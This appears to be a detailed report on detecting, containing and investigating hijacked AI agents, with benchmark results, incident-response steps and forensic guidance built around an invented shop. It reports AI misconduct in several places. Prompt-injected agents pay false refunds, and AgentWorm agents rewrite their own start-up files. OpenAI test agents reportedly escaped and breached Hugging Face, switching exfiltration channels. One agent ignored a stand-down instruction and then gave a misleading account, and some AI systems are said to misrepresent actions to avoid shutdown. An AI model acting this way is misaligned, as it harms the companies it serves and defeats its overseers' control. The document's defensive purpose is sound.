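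In general, if π is the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are genuine is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Catching every malicious call would raise the share of alerts that are true only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 5 false alerts a day, roughly as many as the true ones. A company buying a detector should therefore ask about its false-alarm rate before its detection rate.

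A second check on each alert can reduce false positives. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, adds a step that classifies suspected anomalies. This step reduced its false-positive rate by about 60% on average. The same reduction here would leave 200 false alerts, still about 40 for each true one.

Checking fewer calls can help more by reducing false alerts. If 500 of the 50,000 calls pay out money and all 5 malicious calls are among them, a detector that checks only payments produces about 5 false alerts a day and the same 4.75 true ones. It would miss an attacker who only reads customer records, so the company would need a separate check on large exports.

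### Tests on teams of agents

Attacks make up a far larger share of most published tests than of the activity a company would see. The tests are useful for comparing detectors, but their results need the same correction for how rare real attacks are.

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on teams in which up to 40% of the agents were compromised. The attacks used false memories, manipulated tool outputs, and misleading prompts that resembled normal queries. Two of the detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, represent the team as a graph and look for unusual patterns in its messages, but only G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks.

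The researchers' own method, AcMAS, reads the numbers inside the language model as it writes an answer. It averages these numbers over normal runs to get a reference direction μ, then measures how far an agent's current state h points away from it:

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ.

AcMAS flags an agent when δ exceeds a threshold, set to 0.12 in the experiments. The table gives the range of average results across five sets of tasks. In one mode all agents worked in shared rounds, and in the other, as in the invented shop, each agent acted when work reached it.

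| Detector | Mode | Compromised agents detected | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Shared rounds | 78–82% | 20–26% |
| G-Safeguard | Independent timing | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | Shared rounds | 59–63% | 30–35% |
| BlindGuard | Independent timing | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | Shared rounds | 93–95% | 4–6% |
| AcMAS | Independent timing | 92–94% | 5–7% |

With independent timing, BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than compromised ones. Results for both graph-based detectors also varied widely between runs. AcMAS did much better, but it requires access to the model's internal state, which a company usually lacks when it rents a model from another company. If AcMAS flagged 4% to 7% of the harmless calls in the example above, analysts would receive 2,000 to 3,500 false alerts a day. The attackers in the experiment also didn't try to evade AcMAS.

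A second benchmark shows how much detectors depend on labelled examples. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room, then tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 of the agents' actions, about a fifth of which were wrong. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong action a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

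The best method without any labelled examples scored 0.60. Methods trained only on normal actions scored up to 0.70, and those given labels for 5% of the anomalies reached 0.80. With full labels, the best score was 0.88. These anomalies were honest errors, not attacks, so the scores do not measure how well the methods would catch a hijacked agent, but they suggest that a company with no recorded attacks of its own would have trouble training a detector.

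### Detectors that fail outside their own test

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) also study rare attacks in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In the eleven earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test samples. They ran their own tests on recorded sessions of single agents and calculated what would happen if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

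The sessions came from two sets, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. The first two detectors in the table were trained on AgentDrift examples. The third, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user set. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' outputs, which contain the injected text.

| Detector | Sessions | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | False alerts per true alert at 2% |
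|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 12 |
| Order of tool calls and general behaviour | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 3 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 13 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 18 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 2 |

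The detector in the first row has an AUROC of 0.879, but it raises 12 false alerts for every true one at a 2% attack rate, and about 250 at a 0.1% rate. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work would therefore get more false alerts than the average suggests.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. One that read each session's full text was almost perfect on AgentDrift, but it had learned quirks of how that set's examples were generated. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither set, ranked AgentDojo sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Checking whether an action serves the user's request may generalize better than checking whether a session resembles past attacks. But the same monitor with the same model flagged 3.8%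 of harmless sessions in one set and 31.3% in the other, so a company would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own agents.

Attackers can also exploit what a detector measures. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the hostile tool output, the detector in the first row caught 3.3% of attacks, down from 77.1%, and the second detector caught none. Adding padding takes no skill, though the researchers did not test whether the padded text would still have fooled an agent.

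### Narrow jobs and variable behaviour

An agent with a narrow job should be easier to profile than an employee. The shop's payment agent receives approvals and pays refunds, while an employee may answer email, edit documents and search the web in the same hour.

Two studies found that agents behave more alike when they work on the same task. *Taxi* (2026) compared agents investigating possible security flaws in software, using a similarity score where 1 means the same mix of actions. Two different models working on the same flaw scored 0.58, while one model working on two different flaws scored 0.29, so the task shaped behaviour more than the model did. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each and recorded the commands, files and hosts that the agent used. In 92.2% of comparisons, a group of runs of the same task was more alike than a group that included a run of another task.

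The opposing view is that agents vary too much from run to run for unusual behavior to be a reliable sign of compromise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions because of randomness in the model or changes in its context and surroundings. Bühler and colleagues found that, among tasks an agent completed correctly all three times, it still did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. In the most unusual runs in *Taxi*, the agent looked at test files, templates and configuration. Most of those runs ended in a correct verdict, so an alert on each would mostly have wasted an analyst's time.

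Profiles also go out of date when a company gives its agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding every tool name from a detector that had learned to use those names. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some of the names during training kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%.

The evidence favours profiling agents by task. A payment agent that does one job with a few stable tools is probably easier to profile than a person, but a general coding assistant may be harder. Even a good profile reveals only attacks that change the agent's pattern of actions. In *Taxi*, pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts had investigated almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. The shop's review agent might likewise read the same records and call the same tools whether it correctly refuses a refund or wrongly approves it.

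For the shop's payments, fixed rules are therefore a better first line of detection than a behaviour profile. A refund above the order's value is wrong however normal the agent's behaviour looks, and a rule that compares the two amounts should raise few false alarms. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which concerns AI systems that escape human control, described anomaly detection's record in cybersecurity as mixed and said that human-written patterns of known attacks had historically worked better. They still considered anomaly detection the most practical way to find threats nobody has seen before. The shop could use a behaviour profile for what its rules do not cover, such as an agent that suddenly reads thousands of customer records.

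## Containing and restoring a compromised agent or integration

Much of what security teams routinely do for a hijacked user account works poorly for agents and integrations. A stolen token works without the password, so resetting the password may not stop the attacker. A misled agent has no intruder to lock out, and altered code may run again when the machine restarts.

### The routine for a user account

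The team disables the account and ends its open sessions, since an intruder who has already logged in may stay logged in after the password changes. It resets the password and has the owner register the second login factor again, in case the intruder added a phone of their own. Then it looks for anything the intruder left behind, such as a forwarding rule that could keep sending them copies of incoming mail or an application they approved that could keep reading the mailbox.

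The table shows the nearest equivalent of each step for the three kinds of compromise.

| Hijacked user account | Stolen token or key | Hijacked agent | Tampered component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the account | Make the receiving service refuse the token | Withdraw the agent's permission to act | Isolate the machine or disable the tool |
| End open sessions | Revoke refresh tokens, block access tokens still in use and cancel running exports | Hold its queued requests and its sub-agents' tasks | Stop every process that loaded the component |
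| Reset the password | Issue a new token, once its holder's systems are clean | Remove the hostile text, since a new key changes nothing | Rebuild the machine, then replace every secret the component could read |
| Re-enrol the second factor | Tie the new token to one sender and narrow its scope | Add a check outside the model | Compare the new copy with an approved version |
| Check forwarding rules | Look for keys or accounts the thief created | Check memory, shared files and scheduled tasks | Check start-up files and tool descriptions |
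| Check application consents | Review the vendor's other grants | Review tools and connections the agent added | Review other software from the same publisher |

### Why a reset or restart may change nothing

A password reset can leave an OAuth grant active because the application renews its access with a refresh token rather than the password. Some providers cancel certain grants when a user changes their password, but a grant that an administrator approved for the whole company doesn't depend on any one user's password. Even revoking the grant may not end access immediately, because a service that doesn't recheck the token with the authorisation server will accept an existing access token until it expires.

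Replacing an agent's key does not fix the problem if the agent still reads hostile text. The invented shop's support agent could request the same £900 again, and it might give the new key to the attacker.

Restarting an agent clears its context window, but the agent then reloads its start-up instructions and may retrieve the same memories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an experiment called AgentWorm, in which a single message led agents to write hostile text into their own start-up files. The text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. The agents ran on an unmodified version of OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. Running the agents in temporary, isolated environments stopped the infection completely, because the agents could no longer change the permanent files.

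### Two sources of advice

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, adapts NIST's general guidance on security incidents to AI. Under the framework, containment depends on the system's design. Responders reset the memory of a system that has one, quarantine the document source of a system that looks up documents, and disable the tools of an agent. For prompt injection, the response also depends on where the hostile text came from. Responders suspend the session if a user typed the text, filter or remove the page if it came from a web page, and take the agent offline if it is in the agent's configuration.

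Four of the framework's five case studies are attacks by researchers. The fifth is the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which did not involve an AI agent. An intruder obtained temporary cloud credentials and copied data on more than 106 million people. The advice on revoking credentials is therefore based on long experience, while the advice on poisoned memory is based mostly on laboratory attacks and on reasoning about how to undo them.

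Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, considers a harmful rule that lies dormant in an agent's model, memory or tools until something triggers it. The paper is an analysis of other people's experiments and incidents, and it found no public case in which the whole scenario had happened. In its model, large-scale damage requires

I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U,

where ∧ means "and". Somebody has implanted a rule (I), the rule lasts (D), something triggers it (T), the agent has authority to act (A), a valuable target is within reach (W), and containment and recovery fail (U). The rule also needs a route to many agents. Removing any one of the six conditions prevents the outcome. Authority is usually the best one to remove first, because responders can do so without knowing where the rule is or what triggers it.

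### Containment in order

Responders should revoke the agent's credentials at the services that accept them and make shared storage read-only. If a service stores earlier "allow" decisions, responders have to clear those too. They should not rely on telling the agent to stop, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that some AI systems misrepresent what they are doing to avoid being shut down.

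Containment requires blocking all outgoing connections except those on a short list. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Matsuoka, the agents switched to another channel for moving data whenever one failed. Closing only the channel that responders had noticed would not have been enough.

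Speed matters most when a compromise can spread. Matsuoka breaks down the number of new compromises that each compromised agent causes into

B = λτdsp.

λ is the number of peers a compromised agent contacts per hour, and τ is the number of hours it stays active. The other three terms are the probabilities that the hostile message arrives (d), works (s) and leaves a lasting change (p). Suppose an agent contacts two peers an hour and dsp is 0.2. If responders take three hours to stop each agent, B is 1.2 and the outbreak tends to grow, but if they take two hours, B is 0.8 and it tends to die out.

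**Responders should hold queued and delegated tasks**, because revoking the support agent's key does not recall requests it has already sent. An approval may be waiting for the payment agent, a scheduled job may start overnight, and a sub-agent may have its own credentials. Responders should not delete these tasks, because most probably come from honest customers and the rest are evidence. They also need to find tasks that stopped halfway. If the payment agent paid a refund but had not yet recorded it, restarting the task could pay the customer twice. This advice is based on how task queues work, and would also apply if the agent had merely broken down.

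**Responders should isolate peers that accepted the agent's output.** The blast radius gives the longest list of peers that may be compromised, and message records can shorten it. A peer that has done no harm may still spread the attack. In AgentWorm, a filter that blocked the harmful command could leave the hostile text in place, and the agent could pass it on to others.

Cleaning one group of agents at a time may also fail. In a hypothetical example from Matsuoka, each compromised agent on a shared network compromises an average of 0.75 others in its own group, and each compromised agent in a more isolated group compromises 0.45 in its own. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone. But each compromised networked agent also compromises 0.40 isolated agents, and each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked ones. With all four rates combined, the outbreak grows by about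 9% a round. Responders therefore have to cut the links between the groups before they restore either one.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying a compromised agent's state before containment, while Matsuoka puts cutting the agent's authority first. The two can usually be reconciled, because revoking a credential at another service does not change the agent's memory. The copies must be made before anyone resets the agent, deletes its notes or reinstalls its tools, and they should include the evidence investigators will need to reconstruct its actions.

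Altered code can make it harder to decide which containment step to take first. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a November 2025 version of the npm worm, could destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. Disconnecting an infected computer could therefore set off the damage, while leaving it connected would let the theft continue. Freezing the machine and copying its disk avoids both problems where the company's systems allow it.

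Responders should rebuild the agent from known-good copies, but only after they have cut it off from anything that could contaminate it again, including peers that would synchronise their memories with it.

### Restoring code, tools and memory

Replacing the model is seldom enough, because the harmful text or code may be somewhere else. Matsuoka matches each part of an agent to a repair:

| Part | Repair |
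|---|---|
| Model and any add-ons to its weights | Replace with a verified copy |
| Templates and loading code supplied with the model | Reinstall along with the model |
| Start-up instructions | Restore a signed copy from a place the agent cannot change |
| Tools, skills and plug-ins | Reinstall approved versions on a rebuilt system and replace every credential they could reach |
| Memory and document indexes | Rebuild from records of known origin |
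| Current conversation | Clear it, and quarantine the hostile document before anyone reopens it |

The repairs for code are based on real incidents. Mini Shai-Hulud, for example, was in the settings of coding assistants and editors, so deleting a conversation or replacing a model would not have removed it.

Memory is harder to restore because good and bad entries look alike. The simplest method is restoring a backup from before the attack, but this loses everything the agent has learned since then. It also requires knowing when the attack began, which can be hard because hostile text can lie dormant for weeks. Deleting only the suspicious entries keeps more of the memory. Under the coalition's procedure for memory attacks, responders suspend access to the affected entries and compare them with earlier harmless ones. They then delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset the agent if those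 entries have affected its planning.

However, a deleted note may survive in another form. Agents save text when they choose to or when their system prompt tells them to. They also summarise long conversations and turn past successes into procedures for later use. If the shop's support agent saved a note that one customer's refunds need no check, a later summary might state the same rule in different words, and a search for the original sentence would miss it.

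Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding memory from records that show where each entry came from. The shop could then remove everything derived from the hostile complaint, including summaries, and keep the rest. This is probably the best of the three methods, but it works only if the shop recorded the origins before the attack. Backups also need to be set up in advance. The agent's credentials must not grant permission to change or delete them, and at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration.

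Before the agent returns to work, the coalition advises repeating the original attack. One failed attempt proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If the attack still succeeds with probability p, the number of independent attempts that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If an attack succeeded 30% of the time before the repair, it must fail 9 times in a row when replayed to show with 95% confidence that the repair lowered its success rate. If it succeeded 5% of the time, it must fail 59 times in a row. Even 59 failures would cover only that wording of the attack, so the agent should get its permissions back gradually, with the riskiest ones last.

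### The attack on Microsoft's agent-framework package

Microsoft Agent Framework is a free toolkit for building agents. Developers usually install it with the agent-framework package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python packages. The package has about 192,000 downloads a month.

At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 1.26.1, of Microsoft's Agent Framework Python package on PyPI. SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later, according to the company's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026). PyPI withdrew it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), but the attacker could still publish. Two minutes after the withdrawal, version 1.26.2 appeared with the same code under different file names, and PyPI withdrew it after about eight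 minutes.

Amazon had handled a similar problem in a better order in July 2025, when an attacker used an access token to put destructive instructions into an official release of its coding assistant. Amazon revoked the token and removed the instructions before releasing a clean version. Only a syntax error had prevented the instructions from running.

Installing the package added a small file that Python ran every time it started, even if no program used the framework. The framework's genuine core still worked, so developers had no obvious reason to suspect anything. The malicious code collected passwords and keys from settings, credential files and up to 300 other running programs.

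The code also tried to obtain new credentials. Many programs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, have a managed identity, which lets them request short-lived tokens without storing a password. The code requested these tokens for 12 kinds of service, including storage and Key Vault, where companies keep secrets. It also tried to get identity tokens from Azure DevOps, a system that builds and tests software automatically. Version 1.26.2 also tried to get them from GitHub Actions, which does similar work. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) explains that where a company's Azure account trusts a GitHub workflow, a thief can exchange the workflow's token for access to Azure. In that case, the company may have no stored secret to replace.

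Replacing the stored secrets was not enough to contain the attack. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argued that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". It keeps that ability after the stored secrets are replaced. The security company StepSecurity warned that replacing secrets also doesn't cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued. A company that put its new secrets on the infected machine would have exposed them too, because the malicious code ran again the next time Python started.

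Nobody has confirmed that the code obtained any new tokens. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found an error in the Azure DevOps request that would have made the request fail. The build system's existing access token could still have leaked if a developer had passed it to the affected step.

**The number of victims** is also unclear. TechRadar used the package's average download rate to estimate that the two versions were downloaded about 150 times. Read found that the attacker's collection service had received at most 50 submissions, but a single submission could contain many working credentials.

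Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, advised affected users to treat the whole machine or build job as compromised, replace every credential it could reach, rebuild it from a clean copy, and check their cloud and build logs from 17 November onwards. Taylor also told them to remove copies of the package from internal mirrors and caches, and not to downgrade it in place. Uninstalling it in the usual way would also have run the malicious code again, because the uninstaller starts Python.

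To deal with the new tokens, StepSecurity also advised companies to isolate the machine before running Python on it again, then review which workflows their cloud accounts trust and what each managed identity may do. This advice is based on what the code tried to do, so it applies whether or not any of the requests succeeded.

Users who pinned agent-framework to the clean version, 1.26.0, may have remained at risk. SafeDep found that an account created on the day of the attack could publish agent-framework and five related packages, and that it still had this access on 18 November. A fresh installation of 1.26.0 automatically accepts new releases of four of the related packages, including any published by that account. None of the five had a new release between the account's creation and SafeDep's check. On 25 November, Taylor recommended pinning either agent-framework or the exact sub-packages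 a user needs, but did not mention the account. Pinning every package prevents new releases from being installed automatically, regardless of who can still publish them.

Microsoft has not explained how the attacker gained the right to publish. SafeDep and Read both found no link to the attack earlier in 2026 on durabletask, another Microsoft package.

### Two incidents at the shop

Suppose the shop discovers at 11:00 that a complaint hijacked its support agent at 9:20. The agent has sent 40 refund requests since then. The payment agent has paid 25 of them, another 10 are approved but not yet paid, and the review agent has not yet read the last 5.

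The shop first sets the review agent's software to refuse new requests from the support agent, and holds the 15 requests that haven't been paid. It cancels the single-use tokens for the 10 approved refunds so that no copy of an approval can trigger a payment. Staff then compare all 40 requests with the order records, since the hostile text may have affected more than one customer's case.

Next, the shop copies the support agent's memory and the complaint, and looks for notes that the agent saved after 9:20. The review agent needs the same check because it read the support agent's summaries. The shop removes the hostile text and anything derived from it, and adds a rule that no refund may exceed the price in the order record. The support agent can soon answer delivery questions again, but it regains permission to request refunds only after the tests. The shop needs to replace the support agent's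 key only if the agent could have revealed it.

Suppose a thief has stolen the outside chat service's token. The customer database has to refuse the token immediately, and the shop revokes the refresh token that could be used to get a new one. The shop also cancels any large export still running. The thief may have found passwords in the customer records, as the attackers did in the Drift case, so the shop searches the records for credentials and replaces any it finds.

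The shop should not approve a new connection until the chat company can show that the thief no longer has access to its systems. Otherwise the thief could steal the new token too. When the shop reconnects the service, it can limit the token to the customer in the current conversation. Besides reading the database, the chat service lets shop staff send instructions to the support agent. The shop therefore has to check whether the thief also sent instructions, in which case the agent's memory may need repair.

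### The cost of stopping, and who decides

If the shop stops its payment agent, customers wait for their money and staff have to process refunds by hand. The cost may be worth paying even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose that a full stop costs £200 an hour and a real attack would take £5,000 an hour. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above

200 / 5,000 = 4%.

If only 1% of a detector's alerts are right, an alert from it would not justify shutting the agent down completely. It could still justify holding only refunds above £100. If that costs £20 an hour and prevents 90% of a £5,000 loss, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is right is above 20 / 4,500, or about 0.4%. A company that can only switch its agent fully on or off will either stop work too often or act too late. The coalition similarly suggests disabling individual tools, limiting how fast a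 system may act, or requiring a person's approval.

Someone also needs the authority to act at night or during a busy sale. In the coalition's example division of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries out the decision, legal and compliance staff advise, and communications staff are notified. That division is reasonable for a full shutdown, but consulting lawyers before holding a suspicious payment could take longer than the theft. The shop could let the engineer on duty hold payments or revoke a token immediately, and leave a longer shutdown to the incident commander. This suggestion is based on how quickly agents act, since the coalition gives no evidence that one division of authority works better than another.

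When a service belongs to another company, its customers may have no say in whether it goes offline. Microsoft took the Agent Framework's code repository offline while it investigated, although the malicious code was only in the published packages. On 25 November, eight days after the attack, the repository was still unavailable and Taylor could not say when it would return. This caution is easier to defend because Microsoft did not know how the attacker had got in, or had not said so publicly. But developers who relied on the repository had to work from the copies they already had.

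The coalition recommends settling such responsibilities in contracts. The shop's contract with the chat company could let either side cut the connection without notice, require a warning within hours of a suspected theft, and state what the chat company must prove before the shop reconnects it. The shop should also practise working without the service, because staff who cannot answer customers any other way will be reluctant to switch it off.

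## Reconstructing and reporting what a compromised agent did

After an account takeover, investigators can get much of what they need from the login history. It shows when an unfamiliar device connected and when its session ended, and everything the account did in between is suspect. The invented shop's support agent has no such suspect period because it logged in normally all day. In one hour, it may have sent one false refund request and thirty legitimate ones. To tell them apart, investigators need to know what the agent read before each request, what it retrieved from memory, which tools it called, whose permissions it used and who gave it the task.

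### What to record

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a list of what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Two editors compared agents with other AI systems, and 23 expert coauthors from universities and industry contributed on the subjects they knew. The experts did not each endorse every part, and the paper describes no questionnaire or vote, so the list shows what specialists think is worth recording but not how strongly they agree. The paper also does not test the list on a real incident.

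The list has 17 elements in three groups:

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| The agent and its path | Messages exchanged with the user; the model's reasoning text; the origin and version of outside data; data read and written; the autonomy that the design allowed; the autonomy the agent exercised |
| What the agent could do | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools used, with inputs and responses; actions on the operating system; the agent's identity; the delegation chain; authentication tokens |
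| The team of agents | The planned arrangement of agents; the agents that took part; the protocols that coordinated them; messages between agents |

Several elements come in pairs because investigators cannot tell from a system's design what happened on a given day. Theoretical autonomy is what the designers allowed an agent to do alone, and effective autonomy is what it did alone during the incident. If the shop's payment agent is allowed to pay up to £1,000 without asking anyone, but an employee looked at the £900 refund and clicked "approve", investigators should find out what the employee saw on the screen. An agent can also have more autonomy than its design allows, as when the design requires approval but a tired employee has set the system to approve everything.

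An agent may follow one instruction exactly and improvise on the next, so investigators need to classify each action separately. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, distinguishes actions the user ordered directly, actions the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction, and actions the agent started unprompted. If the evidence does not show which category applies, the investigator records the action as indeterminate.

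### Finding where the £900 came from

Suppose the payment agent has paid £900 for the £40 lamp. The customer may have attacked the shop, but the support agent, its order-lookup tool or the connection between the agents could also be at fault. Investigators can tell these explanations apart by looking for the first record in which £900 appears.

| Cause | Customer's complaint | Order-lookup tool's answer | Refund request as sent | Refund request as received |
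|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requester (the customer) | £900, in hidden text | £40 | £900 | £900 |
| Bad tool | £40 | £900 | £900 | £900 |
| Malicious delegate (the support agent) | £40 | £40 | £900 | £900 |
| Faulty message | £40 | £40 | £40 | £900 |

The payment agent's own log would look the same in all four cases. The shop needs both the sender's and the recipient's copies of a message to recognise that it was faulty, and it has to compare the tool's answer with the order database to confirm that the tool was bad.

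The evidence against the support agent is the weakest. Altered code would leave the records in the third row, but so would a model error or a poisoned note retrieved from memory. A log of memory reads would reveal the note, and comparing the agent's code with the approved version would reveal any alteration. If neither check finds anything, a model error is the most likely explanation, though the records cannot prove it.

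The record should also show whether each tool call used the agent's own permissions or a person's. In AppOmni's test of Now Assist, a log that named only the agents would not have shown that they were working with an administrator's access.

Investigators must also be able to match an agent's references to the right records. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) considers an agent that makes a transfer and cites "in-3", its label for one of the inputs in that run. If the company kept the inputs but not the labels, an investigator can only guess which input the agent meant, and even a correct guess is not evidence. The paper recommends keeping each record together with the labels that applied during the run.

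A tool log shows what an agent submitted and what came back, which can differ considerably from the agent's own explanation. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real incident, with no attacker, in which one agent told another to stand down from installing a tool. The second agent acknowledged this, then went ahead anyway and tried to run a command as administrator, which the system refused. In its own message, the agent blamed missing software and did not mention breaking a rule. The first review found only one installed package, and a forensic review three days after the incident revealed the full damage.

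*POIROT* (2026) has the agents help investigate. Each one analyses the session alone, asks the others what they did or observed, and names the component it believes misbehaved, which may be an agent, a piece of software, a device or a person. This could help investigators decide which part of a long log to read first. But a compromised agent might also take part, and Abedini and colleagues found that one persistent liar can persuade honest agents to abandon correct answers.

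### Why the record may not settle the matter

With ordinary software, investigators often confirm a cause by reproducing the fault. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* points out that an agent may behave differently when it receives the same inputs again, so even a complete reconstruction of them cannot guarantee a single explanation. If the shop replays the complaint a few times and the support agent never requests £900, that does not clear the customer. Nor would the same result after a repair prove that the repair worked. If the agent requests £900 in some replays, the complaint can cause the fraud, but the shop still needs the original records to show that it did.

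Some of the records needed to reconstruct what an agent did may never have existed. OpenClaw saves the user's request, the model's reasoning and the tool calls, which is often enough to trace how one led to another. It does not save the context window it assembles for each step. Its memory and settings may change before anyone examines them, and so may a hostile web page. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want companies to store the full context while the agent runs, with a version number for each outside source. If a source has no versions, or the agent can write to it, they recommend keeping a full copy. Copying an agent's state during containment misses text that was in the context for only one earlier step.

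Clocks on different machines may also differ. Suppose the review agent's clock runs four seconds fast and the payment agent pays two seconds after receiving the approval. In the combined log, the payment appears two seconds before the approval, as if the payment agent had acted on its own. The shop can avoid this by numbering every message and having each reply repeat the number, which establishes the order without relying on clocks.

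A hijacked agent might alter its log if it has permission to write there. The shop should therefore send the records to storage that the agent cannot change. It can also give each record rᵢ a fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's fingerprint and H is a function that turns any text into a short code, in practice a different one for every text. Changing one record then changes every fingerprint after it. If the shop regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with another company, an intruder cannot rewrite the earlier records unnoticed. This does not help with actions that the system never logged, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know what a company reports may design attacks to stay out of it.

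Detailed logs create a risk of their own. A thief found working credentials in records of Cursor's agent sessions. The proposed list includes authentication tokens, which help investigators link an action to a connection. The shop could instead store a fingerprint of each token, which would serve the same purpose but be useless to a thief. Customers' messages are harder to protect this way because investigators need to read them. A full copy of everything the support agent read will also contain a lot of personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit to what they need.

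Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that companies keep more evidence than they disclose. A public report could use fixed categories instead of free text, while a court might see the underlying records. Without limits on public disclosure, someone could attack a company just to force confidential information into its mandatory report. The categories are hard to choose because any narrow enough to show what was distinctive about an attack may also identify the victim.

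### The Hugging Face investigation

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 shows how much evidence investigators may have to read. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its timeline. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Reading every action once, at one minute each, would take a person 293 hours. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but investigators had to examine them to learn this.

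Hugging Face gave much of this work to AI agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents went through the attacker's whole action log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It does not report how many of the agents' conclusions were wrong, which would be useful because the log was full of misleading material. The training organisation SANS describes long monologues by the attacking agents in it, and benchmark code that looked like malware.

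The investigators first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Other companies can prepare for the same problem by choosing and testing a model for investigations in advance.

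While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs from a third party's test environment that the agents had used as a base, and matched the commands in them with records from its own servers. A victim without access to the attacker's base would be able to reconstruct less of what happened. Even with these logs, the 17,600 actions are only the ones that investigators could recover.

A quick reading of the log did not reveal who was responsible, and when Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model had driven the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI investigated its own agents after an alert on 19 July and the next day found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its response, and had come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI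 server. The companies identified the source only by comparing their records, a week after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered activity covered about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Such a correction changes which logs investigators need to search and which security measures they need to assess.

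Finding out why the models acted as they did requires still more access. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks outside investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The shop rents its models, so it could do none of this without the developer's help, although its own records might still show what its agents did.

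### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit decisions, and some safety components of regulated products. A serious incident leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these outcomes:

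- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

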